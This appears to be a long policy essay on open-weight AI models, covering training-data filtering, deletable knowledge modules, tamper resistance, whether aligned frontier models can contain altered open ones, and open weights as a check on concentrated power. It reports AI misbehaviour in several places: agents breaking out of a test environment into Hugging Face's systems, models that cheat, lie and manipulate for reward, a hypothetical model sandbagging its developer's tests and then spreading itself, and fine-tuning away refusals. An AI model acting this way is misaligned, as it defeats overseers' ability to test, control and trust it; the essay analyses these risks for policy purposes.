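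They expect the main obstacle to be data. The documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. That is a serious barrier for one person working alone, but only one person has to overcome it and post the result for others to use.

Filtering doesn't always work this well. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of their training data, but the resulting model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by only a third. Casper and colleagues mention that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and they suspect that the details matter a lot.

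One such detail is how much text the filter removes at a time. A document that is harmless as a whole can contain a few hazardous sentences, and models can learn from such small amounts of text. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from occasional phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual words and fragments of words instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The model trained on word-level filtering also needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text to recover as the RMU model did.

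Less encouragingly, their results show that as the models grew, restoring the missing subject took less compute relative to the original training. This relative compute fell even faster for RMU, so filtering kept its advantage, but the largest model tested is far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

### Why ignorance lasts longer, and where it fails

An attacker can remove a model's refusals by changing only how it uses knowledge it already has. Every training example teaches the same behavior, compliance, so a small number of examples carries over to requests of all kinds. Restoring missing knowledge takes more examples, because it consists of thousands of separate facts and learning one doesn't supply the next. The blog version of EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* argues that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one even if all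 its refusals are removed.

However, a filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Their filtered models answered these well when given the relevant summary, because the questions then required comprehension but no prior knowledge of the subject. A defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, stopped models from using the summary. But no defence worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

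How much this matters depends on who has the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a person can find a document with a search tool, the person can read it without the model. That argument is reasonable for a single document that answers a question, but weaker for a long project in which a model might read hundreds of papers, pick out the important ones and explain them to a beginner. Human experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks knowledge of the subject would be at some disadvantage even with the whole internet to search. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

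A model might also work out some of what the filter removed. Models sometimes infer general facts from scattered hints, so Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless training data. The better a model reasons, the less a developer can assume that it lacks the knowledge in a document removed from its training data. Filtering probably works best for detailed practical knowledge that is hard to find and hard to deduce.

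O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false biology, in addition to withholding sensitive knowledge from them. This brought no clear improvement over filtering alone, and the filtered models' scores on the test of sensitive knowledge often went up.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering keeps the removed knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer that wanted one version with virology and one without would have to train two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get both versions from a single training run. The company AE Studio did the work with Anthropic. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited it as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

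Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. These groups are the modules. On general text, the main part of the network learns in the normal way. On a virology paper, the main part and the virology module make the prediction together, but they don't learn from it equally. The module always updates its weights, while the main part does so only some of the time (half the time, in the principal experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The output of a layer is

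$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is what enters the layer, $E_1$ is the main part, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The main part is always on. With four modules there are $2^4 = 16$ possible versions of the model. A developer that wanted to publish the weights could delete the sensitive modules first, so the download wouldn't contain them.

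Roland and colleagues scored the modular model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it performed equally well. A score of 1 means the modular model matches the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means it matches the ordinary model halfway through training.

In a small trial on children's stories sorted by topic, the model scored 0.95 on topics whose modules were on. On one topic whose module was off, it scored 0.61, close to the 0.65 of a model that had never seen stories on that topic. The researchers then used web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module again worked about as well as filtering its topic out of the training data, and performance on general text stayed close to normal.

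GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data was unlabelled, which is closer to real conditions. It scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, against 0.85 for filtering. The researchers think that once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs related unlabelled material.

There is less evidence on tampering. To test whether an attacker could restore a deleted subject, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about half a million fragments of text. GRAM held up about as well as filtering, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. But O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text in their attack, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power would partly restore the subject.

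In tests of models with up to 5 billion weights, the larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on deleted subjects. The larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones, so a large model without its virology module could be better at virology than a small model that has one.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they carried out tasks. Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

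This kind of release also has a drawback that the experiments don't measure. The developer would keep the complete model, so everyone would get the general abilities, but only the developer and the customers it trusts would have the sensitive ones. That may be a reasonable compromise for virology, but it does less for people who support open weights because they want outsiders to have the same abilities as the developer.

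### When harmful and useful knowledge overlap

Biology is a fairly favourable case for filtering, because much of the most worrying knowledge is in a specialised literature that most users never need. Even so, Rathi and Radford's filtered models lost a little general biology along with the medicine, though nothing in other sciences. The models also distinguished poorly between branches of medicine, so a developer couldn't easily train one to discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease.

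Cybersecurity is much harder. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether someone plans to repair it or exploit it, and that skill is close to ordinary competence at reading code. A filter could remove descriptions of known attacks, but removing the underlying ability would probably mean taking out so much programming material that the model would no longer be any good at programming, which is one of the main things people want from it. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question, and Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible for some abilities, whatever the method.

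The evidence from GRAM's cybersecurity module is inconclusive. The module was trained on academic papers about security, while most of the computer code was used to train the main part of the network. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting the text of such papers, but the researchers didn't test whether it also made the model worse at finding flaws in software.

So filtering may offer real protection against some biological misuse but very little against hacking, the ability AISI tracks when it compares open and closed models. A developer that says it has filtered its training data should say which subjects it removed.

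### Values and aims

An alignment guarantee covers both what a model knows and what it tries to do, and filtering has had poor results with the second. Two other groups of researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, then gave the models normal safety training. The filtered models were less robust than unfiltered ones against some attacks. O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on one group's models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning.

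They hypothesise that toxicity, or willingness to help with a crime, is a tendency that needs no precise knowledge. A model can insult someone using words it learned from harmless text. It may even need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. This hypothesis fits the results on both sides.

Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, their finely filtered models refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. They think the filtered models had learned to notice unfamiliar material, which is easier than judging whether a familiar request is harmful. But the refusal is still a trained behaviour, so a user with the weights could presumably train it away, leaving only the missing medical knowledge as an obstacle.

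Honesty, acceptance of human correction and lack of interest in power are tendencies in this sense. A developer can't delete the documents that teach deception, because deception appears throughout novels, history and the news. And a person who wants to give a model different aims doesn't have to supply rare facts.

Filtering could still make a model with bad aims less dangerous by limiting what it can do, for example by withholding information on how to make a pathogen. But the abilities that matter most for loss of control are probably planning, persuasion and programming, which also make a model useful. The methods that best survive tampering therefore help mainly against misuse, and only where the misuse depends on specialised knowledge.

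### What "tamper-resistant" can honestly mean

Independent testing laboratories rate some safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled attacker with specified tools. The rating doesn't guarantee that a safe will never open. A claim that a model is tamper-resistant should likewise specify which ability the developer tried to limit, which attacks the testers tried, how much data and computing they used, and how they measured the result. One meaningful claim would be that a model "resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million fragments of biology text, as measured by multiple-choice questions." The label "tamper-resistant" gives readers very little information without numbers, particularly if only the inventors have run the tests.

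Even a well-tested estimate of the resources needed to remove a model's safeguards can go out of date, because someone may find an attack that takes fewer resources a month later. Copies of the model that have already been released will still have only the protection they had on the day of release.

Making limits more expensive to remove is still worthwhile. It stops casual misusers and makes honest users less likely to damage the limits by accident. It may also delay serious attackers, which helps somewhat if other people use the time to prepare. If every holder of a model had to spend $50,000 to restore a dangerous ability, very few would. But once one of them posts the altered weights, everyone else only has to download them. How much the overall risk falls therefore depends on how the cost of removal compares with the budget of the most determined capable group that is willing to share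 its work, and the developer has no way of knowing that budget.

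## Could well-aligned leading models contain the danger from altered open ones?

If limits built into the weights can't stop a determined person, somebody will eventually run a dangerous copy of any capable open model. That may be tolerable if the strongest AI systems are aligned and can protect people from the weaker ones. Someone who argues this accepts most of the case against open weights and rejects only the premise that one altered copy is enough to cause a catastrophe.

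The computer scientist Boaz Barak holds a version of the view that well-aligned leading models could contain the danger. His *Six thoughts on AI safety* (2025) claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) reports that Barak more recently proposed that aligned AIs should stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak doesn't expect this on the current path. It would require a cap on how fast AI improves, and he knows of no good way to set one.

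### A problem for the laboratories?

Many safety researchers have had a simpler reason to worry less about open models. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an early-2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes what several of them said in August 2024 when asked why nearly all work on controlling AI concerned models inside the big laboratories. Their most common answer was that closed models would stay well ahead. Any tendency to escape control would therefore appear in a laboratory first, and developers would stop publishing weights, or governments would make them stop, before open models could escape control too. The post calls this position "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem" and raises four problems with it.

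A laboratory may not tell anyone what it has seen, and the world still depends heavily on it for a warning. In early 2025 even Anthropic, whose promises the post rates as probably the strongest, committed to publishing safety summaries only for models it had deployed, not for those in development. Outsiders now learn more. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, covers three incidents in which OpenAI or Anthropic models acted against real systems without specific authorisation. In the autumn Anthropic gave staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, extensive access to study how fast its models were improving. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's public report, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an employee of its competitor OpenAI. IST still counts disclosure standards among the open questions.

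Researchers also don't agree on what would count as a warning. By early 2025, models had schemed against their instructions in experiments, and experts disputed whether this mattered. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. This was much less artificial than the experiments, but people still drew different lessons from it. Mowshowitz complains in *AI #178* that OpenAI wanted to present the break-in as largely a matter of infrastructure and safeguards, while he saw severe misalignment that would get worse by default. If experts can disagree about an actual break-in, a subtler sign of danger is unlikely to make every developer stop.

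The third problem is that one developer who keeps publishing weights can undo the restraint of all the others. The post's main example, Meta, is out of date, but Chinese developers now lead in open models, so the objection still stands. The wish to publish is not confined to China either. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies supported open weights in a July 2026 letter, as Scott Alexander recounts on Astral Codex Ten.

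Finally, governments haven't committed to intervening. That same July, the White House considered banning Chinese open models from the United States, according to *AI #178*, and two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *AI #179 Part 2* describes as including a new emergency shutdown authority. Politicians are clearly more interested than they were in early 2025, but neither step commits anyone to stopping open releases once models reach a particular level of ability.

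In the discussion under the LessWrong post, a researcher who develops control techniques gave a good answer to part of this question. The researcher pointed out that such work assumes a cautious developer because no other kind would use the techniques, and that this is not a prediction of how many developers will be cautious. The researcher also thought the world would be better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, had aligned or controlled models, even while others ran misaligned AIs without safeguards. The controlled models could defend against attacks, compete with the misaligned ones for resources, and do research. This approach doesn't require open releases to stop in time, so the third and fourth problems don't undermine it, but it does require the aligned or controlled models to be stronger than the misaligned ones.

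Another commenter pointed out that publishing weights gives weak groups a strong model but not the chips to run it on a large scale. Superior computing power should therefore help against a rogue AI that has to grow or fight. Somebody else replied that it would help much less against a person who only needs advice on making a weapon.

### Six months, and a shortage of chips

Alexander hopes that aligned closed models could use their six-month lead to warn people and prepare, but this depends on the lead lasting. He says on Astral Codex Ten that it has held for several years and that he expects it to continue. He thinks the balance between attack and defence will favour the aligned side even afterwards, but he doesn't argue for this, and much of his case depends on it.

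He also explains why he objected to OpenAI's original plan in 2016 to make its work open. People then thought AI would be a clever algorithm, so anyone with a copy might become a leading laboratory. But progress turned out to take enormous computing power, and most people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one.

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, applies this to recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs, which build better ones again. The post, which appeared on LessWrong in November 2026, makes two claims about why open models won't start such a process soon. They aren't intelligent enough or able to work for long enough without help, and organisations outside the frontier lack the computing power for the research. The models inside the leading laboratories are far ahead at AI research, and the gap is probably widening.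 danielms therefore wants governments to stop frontier development and sees no need to ban open weights for that purpose. (The author works for a company that serves open models, and says so.)

The first claim won't hold for long. If open models trail by roughly half a year, they will soon have whatever research ability the closed ones have today, unless the gap in that skill really is growing. The shortage of computing power should last longer. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and most of the best open models come from China. The shortage is reassuring about hobbyists, but less so about the companies that train those models, which have large computing clusters and can use their own models to help develop the next generation.

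It is also possible that no developer is close to runaway AI progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback from AI into AI progress would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. If he is right, an open model is unlikely to leap past the leading ones. But the leading developers can't count on pulling out of reach either, so the defence has to work with a lead of about the present size.

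### When would a release be too dangerous?

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a June 2025 post by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives specific conditions. He wrote it after Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its new Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. He asked whether it would be bad for models of that kind to have open weights.

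He guessed that such releases would kill around 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. His stated figures, 30 million deaths and an added yearly chance of somewhat more than 0.1%, give somewhat more than 30,000, so he must be allowing for a chance well above 0.1% or for worse diseases. Even so, he thought the releases probably did more good than harm, because they let outsiders do safety research that needs full access to a model and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so a small reduction in that risk could outweigh a very large number of deaths. He wouldn't campaign for the releases, but he thought people worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against them.

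Greenblatt expected open releases to do more harm than good once a model could substantially speed up AI research, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast. He expected the same once a model was capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, which means that it can copy itself to new computers, keep itself running and adjust to obstacles without human help. He was less certain whether the ability to speed up research on new biological weapons would also tip the balance. He also opposed releases that would reveal important new training methods to competitors.

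No one can tell exactly when a model meets these conditions. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. That is above Greenblatt's first threshold of 1.5, but the figure includes progress from all causes, and sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* attribute much of the increase to spending on computing. If AI is responsible for at least half of the speed-up, closed models have reached the threshold, and open ones could follow during 2027.

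Greenblatt thought it somewhat unlikely that large companies or governments would want to publish models that capable, though he allowed that they might underestimate a model. In one commenter's scenario, a model deliberately performs badly in its developer's tests, the developer publishes it, and it then spreads by itself. Greenblatt's case for release also depends on the assumption that the world will handle AI rather poorly. He says that if he expected competent handling of future risks, the research benefits would be worth less and the deaths wouldn't be worth accepting. But he might come to favour very capable open models if somebody had basically solved misalignment. Well-aligned leading models could therefore strengthen the case for openness, depending on how dangerous biological misuse was by then.

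### What a lead has to cover

A lead protects people only if they finish preparing before it runs out. Let $L$ be the lead, $r$ the time it takes to recognise a danger and tell those who must act, and $d$ the time it takes to build and install a defence. The defence is ready before open models catch up if

$$r + d < L$$

and otherwise people are exposed for $r + d - L$. The table compares a repair to a common program, which might take six weeks to write and install widely, with a replacement for the encryption that protects most internet traffic, which might take five years. All the durations are illustrative.

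| Defence | Lead | Time before those who must act know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, 1.5 months | 6 months | 2 months | Ready 2.5 months early |
| Software repair, 1.5 months | 6 months | 5 months | Exposed for 2 weeks |
| New encryption, 60 months | 6 months | 2 months | Exposed for 56 months |
| New encryption, 60 months | 12 months | 2 months | Exposed for 50 months |

Whether the repair keeps people safe depends on prompt disclosure. Neither prompt disclosure nor a doubled lead would help much with the encryption, so people would have to rely on there being few attackers, on some temporary protection, or on having started years earlier.

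Both cases resemble events in late 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes "Black October", when a burst of critical software flaws became public and people rushed to repair them. He reads the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, but expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. One repair takes weeks, and thousands at once take longer because the same people have to make them and many owners of old equipment never install them.

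In December, American security agencies and companies including Amazon, Apple and Google urged a rapid switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after new discoveries in cryptography. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, remarks that some AI discoveries could be terrifying if American closed models didn't have a large lead. That is a fair point in favour of the lead. But when the White House ordered federal systems to switch in 2022, it set a goal of 2035, so even an emergency effort is likely to take much longer than six months. The world had replacement methods ready because cryptographers had foreseen the threat decades earlier, without first seeing a dangerous model.

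What happens after the six months depends on the kind of danger. In cybersecurity, much depends on whether attackers or defenders have better tools, so defenders with a permanent lead keep some advantage even as open models improve. But if someone uses an open model to help make a contagious pathogen, a stronger model can't make that pathogen less contagious. It may help scientists develop a vaccine, but clinical trials and manufacturing take time. Against this kind of threat, a lead delays the danger only once, until open models become capable enough to help make a pathogen.

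The leaders need the same months for their own safety work. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. If competitors don't slow down too, a six-week delay uses up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don't Include Open Source AI*, which also criticizes the leading laboratories' plans, suggests for this reason that open models may be riskier when the leaders slow down.

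### Are the leaders aligned?

The evidence so far suggests they could not. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who helped invent one of the main methods for training AI assistants, gave three lectures on the subject in November 2026. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't regard humans as obstacles and weren't trying to take full control. He would put the chance of a takeover at about one in two if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

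People inside AI laboratories share some of this worry. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress others.

A model may not need perfect alignment to be useful in defence. Under close supervision, an unreliable model can still search for software flaws, because a person or another program can check each flaw it reports. But if attacks are so fast that defenders must let their AIs act without waiting for approval, a misaligned model would have wide access to important systems and permission to use it. Defenders would then have to rely more on the models' alignment because supervising them would be harder.

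The argument that leading models could contain the danger from altered open ones fails if the leading models are themselves misaligned. In that case, there is also much less reason to single out open models as a loss-of-control risk, since the most capable models are closed.

### Somebody has to stay ahead

Suppose the lead holds, the leaders' models are aligned, and their owners disclose dangers promptly. A few organisations then have systems that nobody else can match, and everyone else's safety depends on those organisations keeping that advantage. Defenders of open weights want to prevent something very close to this. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger because he expects people to get nearly all their information through AI.

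Good alignment doesn't remove this fear, and could make it worse. A model that reliably does what its developer intends is a better tool for gaining power, whether the developer wants that power or a government with authority over it does. Anthropic makes a similar point when it warns that foreign governments could use powerful models to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. People in other countries may reasonably wonder why a permanent American lead should reassure them. For the defence to be safe for everyone, the leading models would have to be aligned with something broader than their owners' wishes, or outsiders would need a way to check the owners.

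Removing the lead has a drawback too. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) proposes requiring AI companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, and expects this to slow AI development. Internal models would be exempt. Banks, hospitals and software companies that buy access to the best public models would no longer have better tools than their attackers, while AI companies could keep stronger models for themselves. The gap between AI companies and the public would remain, and might widen if those companies decided to sell less.

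How much inequality the defence requires depends on what the leaders do with their advantage. If a strong model finds a flaw and its owner gives everyone the fix, people benefit without having to obey the owner or even trust it much, since others can inspect the fix. But finding and stopping rogue AIs on other people's computers requires surveillance and the ability to overpower whoever is running them. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* similarly notes that a government able to halt AI development completely would need a huge amount of centralised power. Although Alexander relies on the leaders staying ahead, he concedes on Astral Codex Ten that without open weights people have fewer and harder ways to avoid becoming "corporate serfs".

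### Would several leaders help?

One compromise is to have several well-aligned leading models that compete with and check one another. *What Success Might Look Like* sketches such a world, in which many superintelligent AIs run businesses under human direction and no single AI is in charge. It doesn't set out to explain how to reach that world.

Adding leaders has opposite effects on two probabilities. If each of $n$ leaders independently has a chance $a$ of being aligned, then

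$$P(\text{all aligned}) = a^n \qquad P(\text{at least one aligned}) = 1-(1-a)^n$$

With $a$ at 80%, a single leader has an 80% chance of being aligned. With four leaders, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one is aligned, but only a 41% chance that all of them are. More leaders therefore make the world safer if one aligned leader can hold off a misaligned equal, but more dangerous if one misaligned leader is enough for disaster. Independence is also doubtful here, because the leading companies train their models in similar ways and could all make the same mistake, which would leave four leaders little better than one.

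Competition also makes it harder for the leading companies to use their lead over open models. Two companies may both be six months ahead of open models but only days apart, so neither can pause for long without falling behind the other. *We Have No Plan* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that a country only two months ahead of its rival would have no margin for safety. Amodei is more hopeful about competition between companies. According to Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he accepts that a company can spread good practices from second or joint first place, and says that Anthropic has sometimes given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. A company willing to come second can slow down, but it still needs the company in first place to be careful.

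Having several leading companies would reduce dependence on any one of them. Customers could leave a company that abused its position, and one company could use its model to look for flaws or hidden loyalties in another's. The gap between the leaders and everyone else would remain, because the defence depends on it. The companies would need to be independent of one another in practice. Today the leading closed developers are all American, so a single government can put pressure on all of them.

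## How would open release keep power from concentrating?

Even if several leading AI developers competed, everyone else would still rent AI from them, on terms that the developers or their government could change. Defenders of open weights want people to hold the models themselves. Many of the benefits they expect would make users more independent, which is valuable, but only some would restrain anyone in power.

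### Where the argument came from

When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, they feared that one company or government might gain sole control of a very powerful AI. They wanted to spread the technology as widely as possible, and Altman expected that many AIs, used by many people, would stop the occasional bad actor. But in a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published eight years later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. OpenAI at first held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 and its successors closed, and didn't publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in 2025.

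In an essay that accompanied Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg also argued that open release would keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies. He gave a commercial reason too. Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed platform again, as it had depended on Apple's for its phone apps. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, and in 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights. Even so, Meta was among the first 25 signatories of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the public letter of 24 July in favour of open release. OpenAI signed later.

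The argument may be sound even though its best-known corporate supporters have retreated from it. But open release is a weak check on power if a company can end it by changing its mind.

### The full model and the narrow window

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who teaches free online courses, made the most careful early statement of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was answering a white paper, many of whose authors had links to OpenAI and Google, that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most powerful models. Howard starts from the premise, which critics of open weights share, that nobody can make a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can make such a computer or pen. He concludes that the only way to prevent misuse is to keep people from using the model directly and offer them a restricted service instead.

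The people inside the company still have the full model, though. They can fine-tune it, study and change its weights, and use it without the restrictions that apply to customers. They can also use it to build its successor faster than outsiders could, so their advantage grows. Howard thinks that if AI becomes extremely powerful, this gap will be too large for a society to survive. The officials who are supposed to regulate the companies would be among those without full access.

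Some of this has turned out to be true. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that OpenAI has described research models that it doesn't release and that it trains to help even when a request would lead to unsafe answers. Insiders also get new models before the public does. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it that June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still hadn't released it four months later.

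Howard adds that secrecy would not work, because anyone who badly wanted a full model could steal it, bribe an employee or spend about $100 million (his 2023 figure) on training one. The "haves" would then include large companies, governments and organised crime, and the people left with the restricted service would mostly be those who obeyed the rules. This argument is in slight tension with his main fear, since power becomes less concentrated the more easily models leak, but his concern here is that they would leak to the wrong people.

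Howard also argues that licensing would be an unnecessary nuisance if AI progress stalls, and would give a few organisations control of the most powerful technology in history if AI becomes that. But an open release would also be most dangerous in the second case, and Howard accepts that an open model can never come with the same safety guarantees as a closed one, because anyone can fine-tune it. He thinks those guarantees aren't worth the concentration of power, and that society has time to find something better. He based that timing on a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%, which looks far too low in late 2026.

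Howard has since co-founded Answer.AI, a research company that publishes small models and tools for training larger ones at home, so he has stayed with his position. His remedy is limited, though, because publishing a model closes the gap only for that model. A company that releases its second-best model and keeps the best one private still has the advantage he describes, but a smaller one.

### A copy that nobody can withdraw

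On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody within hours.

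The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It didn't object to the government having such a power, but wanted the government to use it under a statute and through a fair and transparent process, and said this order met neither condition.

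The Commerce Department restored access in stages. After two weeks it let named "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future models and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reconsider, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but warned that this shouldn't become the long-term default, as NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

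Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that it is never a good idea to have only one option. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) also quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who expected Chinese open models to become an attractive back-up for some uses. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, according to R Street's *Model Panic*. A Canadian hospital that downloaded it would have had a model that neither Washington nor Z.ai could switch off. Takedown requests would have done little to stop copies from spreading. Meta sent such requests after its first LLaMA leaked, but the weights remained widely available, according to the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation.

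A back-up is useful even to people who never use it, because it limits what anyone can demand by threatening to cut them off. Let $V_h$ be what a hosted model is worth to a customer each year, $V_o$ what the best open model would be worth, and $c$ the yearly cost of switching to it and running it. The most the customer would give up to keep the hosted model is

$$V_h - (V_o - c)$$

as long as the open model is worth more than it costs. Suppose a company gets $10 million a year of value from a hosted model and could get $7 million from an open one at a cost of $1 million. The threat of a cut-off is then worth $4 million to whoever makes it, instead of $10 million. The protection weakens when open models fall further behind or cost more to run.

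It also covers only models that have already been released. A government can still forbid the next release, and American export law may suit that purpose better than it suited the June order. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, but he thinks the weights fit export law most clearly because they are the technology. Anyone relying on downloads therefore needs at least one capable developer somewhere that wants to keep publishing and whose government allows it.

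### Competition, and what it leaves alone

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the more than 250 organisations that had signed the July letter by August, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, computing and applications. They also argue that customers who can run and adapt a model themselves won't be locked into one provider or lose what they have built with the model.

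Only the owner of a closed model decides who may sell access to it, whereas any company with suitable servers can offer an open-weight model, within its licence. Hosts therefore compete on price, and a dissatisfied customer can move to another host without changing models. Customers can also run the model themselves and keep their own records. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give twenty million ChatGPT conversations, with the users' identities removed, to news organisations that were suing it. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* notes that OpenAI could produce the conversations because they were on its servers. A court can still demand records from a business that runs its own model, but the business will know about the demand.

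Many of the signatories would gain commercially from this. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run open models, Amazon and Microsoft rent out the servers, and most of the smaller firms build products on top of models and would like them to be cheap. Their interest helps explain which kind of concentration the letter is about, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Even if models were cheap and plentiful, a handful of companies could still own most of the chips and data centres.

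Open-source software is a discouraging precedent. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy, observes that today's dominant technology companies grew up in a period that embraced open-source software. Investing in open models could likewise lead to more concentration in some markets. *Open for Business* (2023) similarly concludes that even the most open AI systems don't by themselves produce meaningful competition or democratic access. Scott (2026), criticising the July letter from the left, objects that a release lets people use a corporate product but gives workers and the public no power over how companies make it.

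Users can also remain dependent on a supplier after they download a model. In March 2026 Rakuten launched what it presented as Japan's largest model, with some government funding, and people who looked at its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, which gives both examples, warns that an institution able to spread these models can also ration them. Japan and Singapore can keep the models they have indefinitely, but for the next generation they would need the Chinese companies to keep publishing, or someone else to catch up. They are still dependent, though in a better position than Anthropic's foreign customers were on 12 June.

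### Inspection from outside

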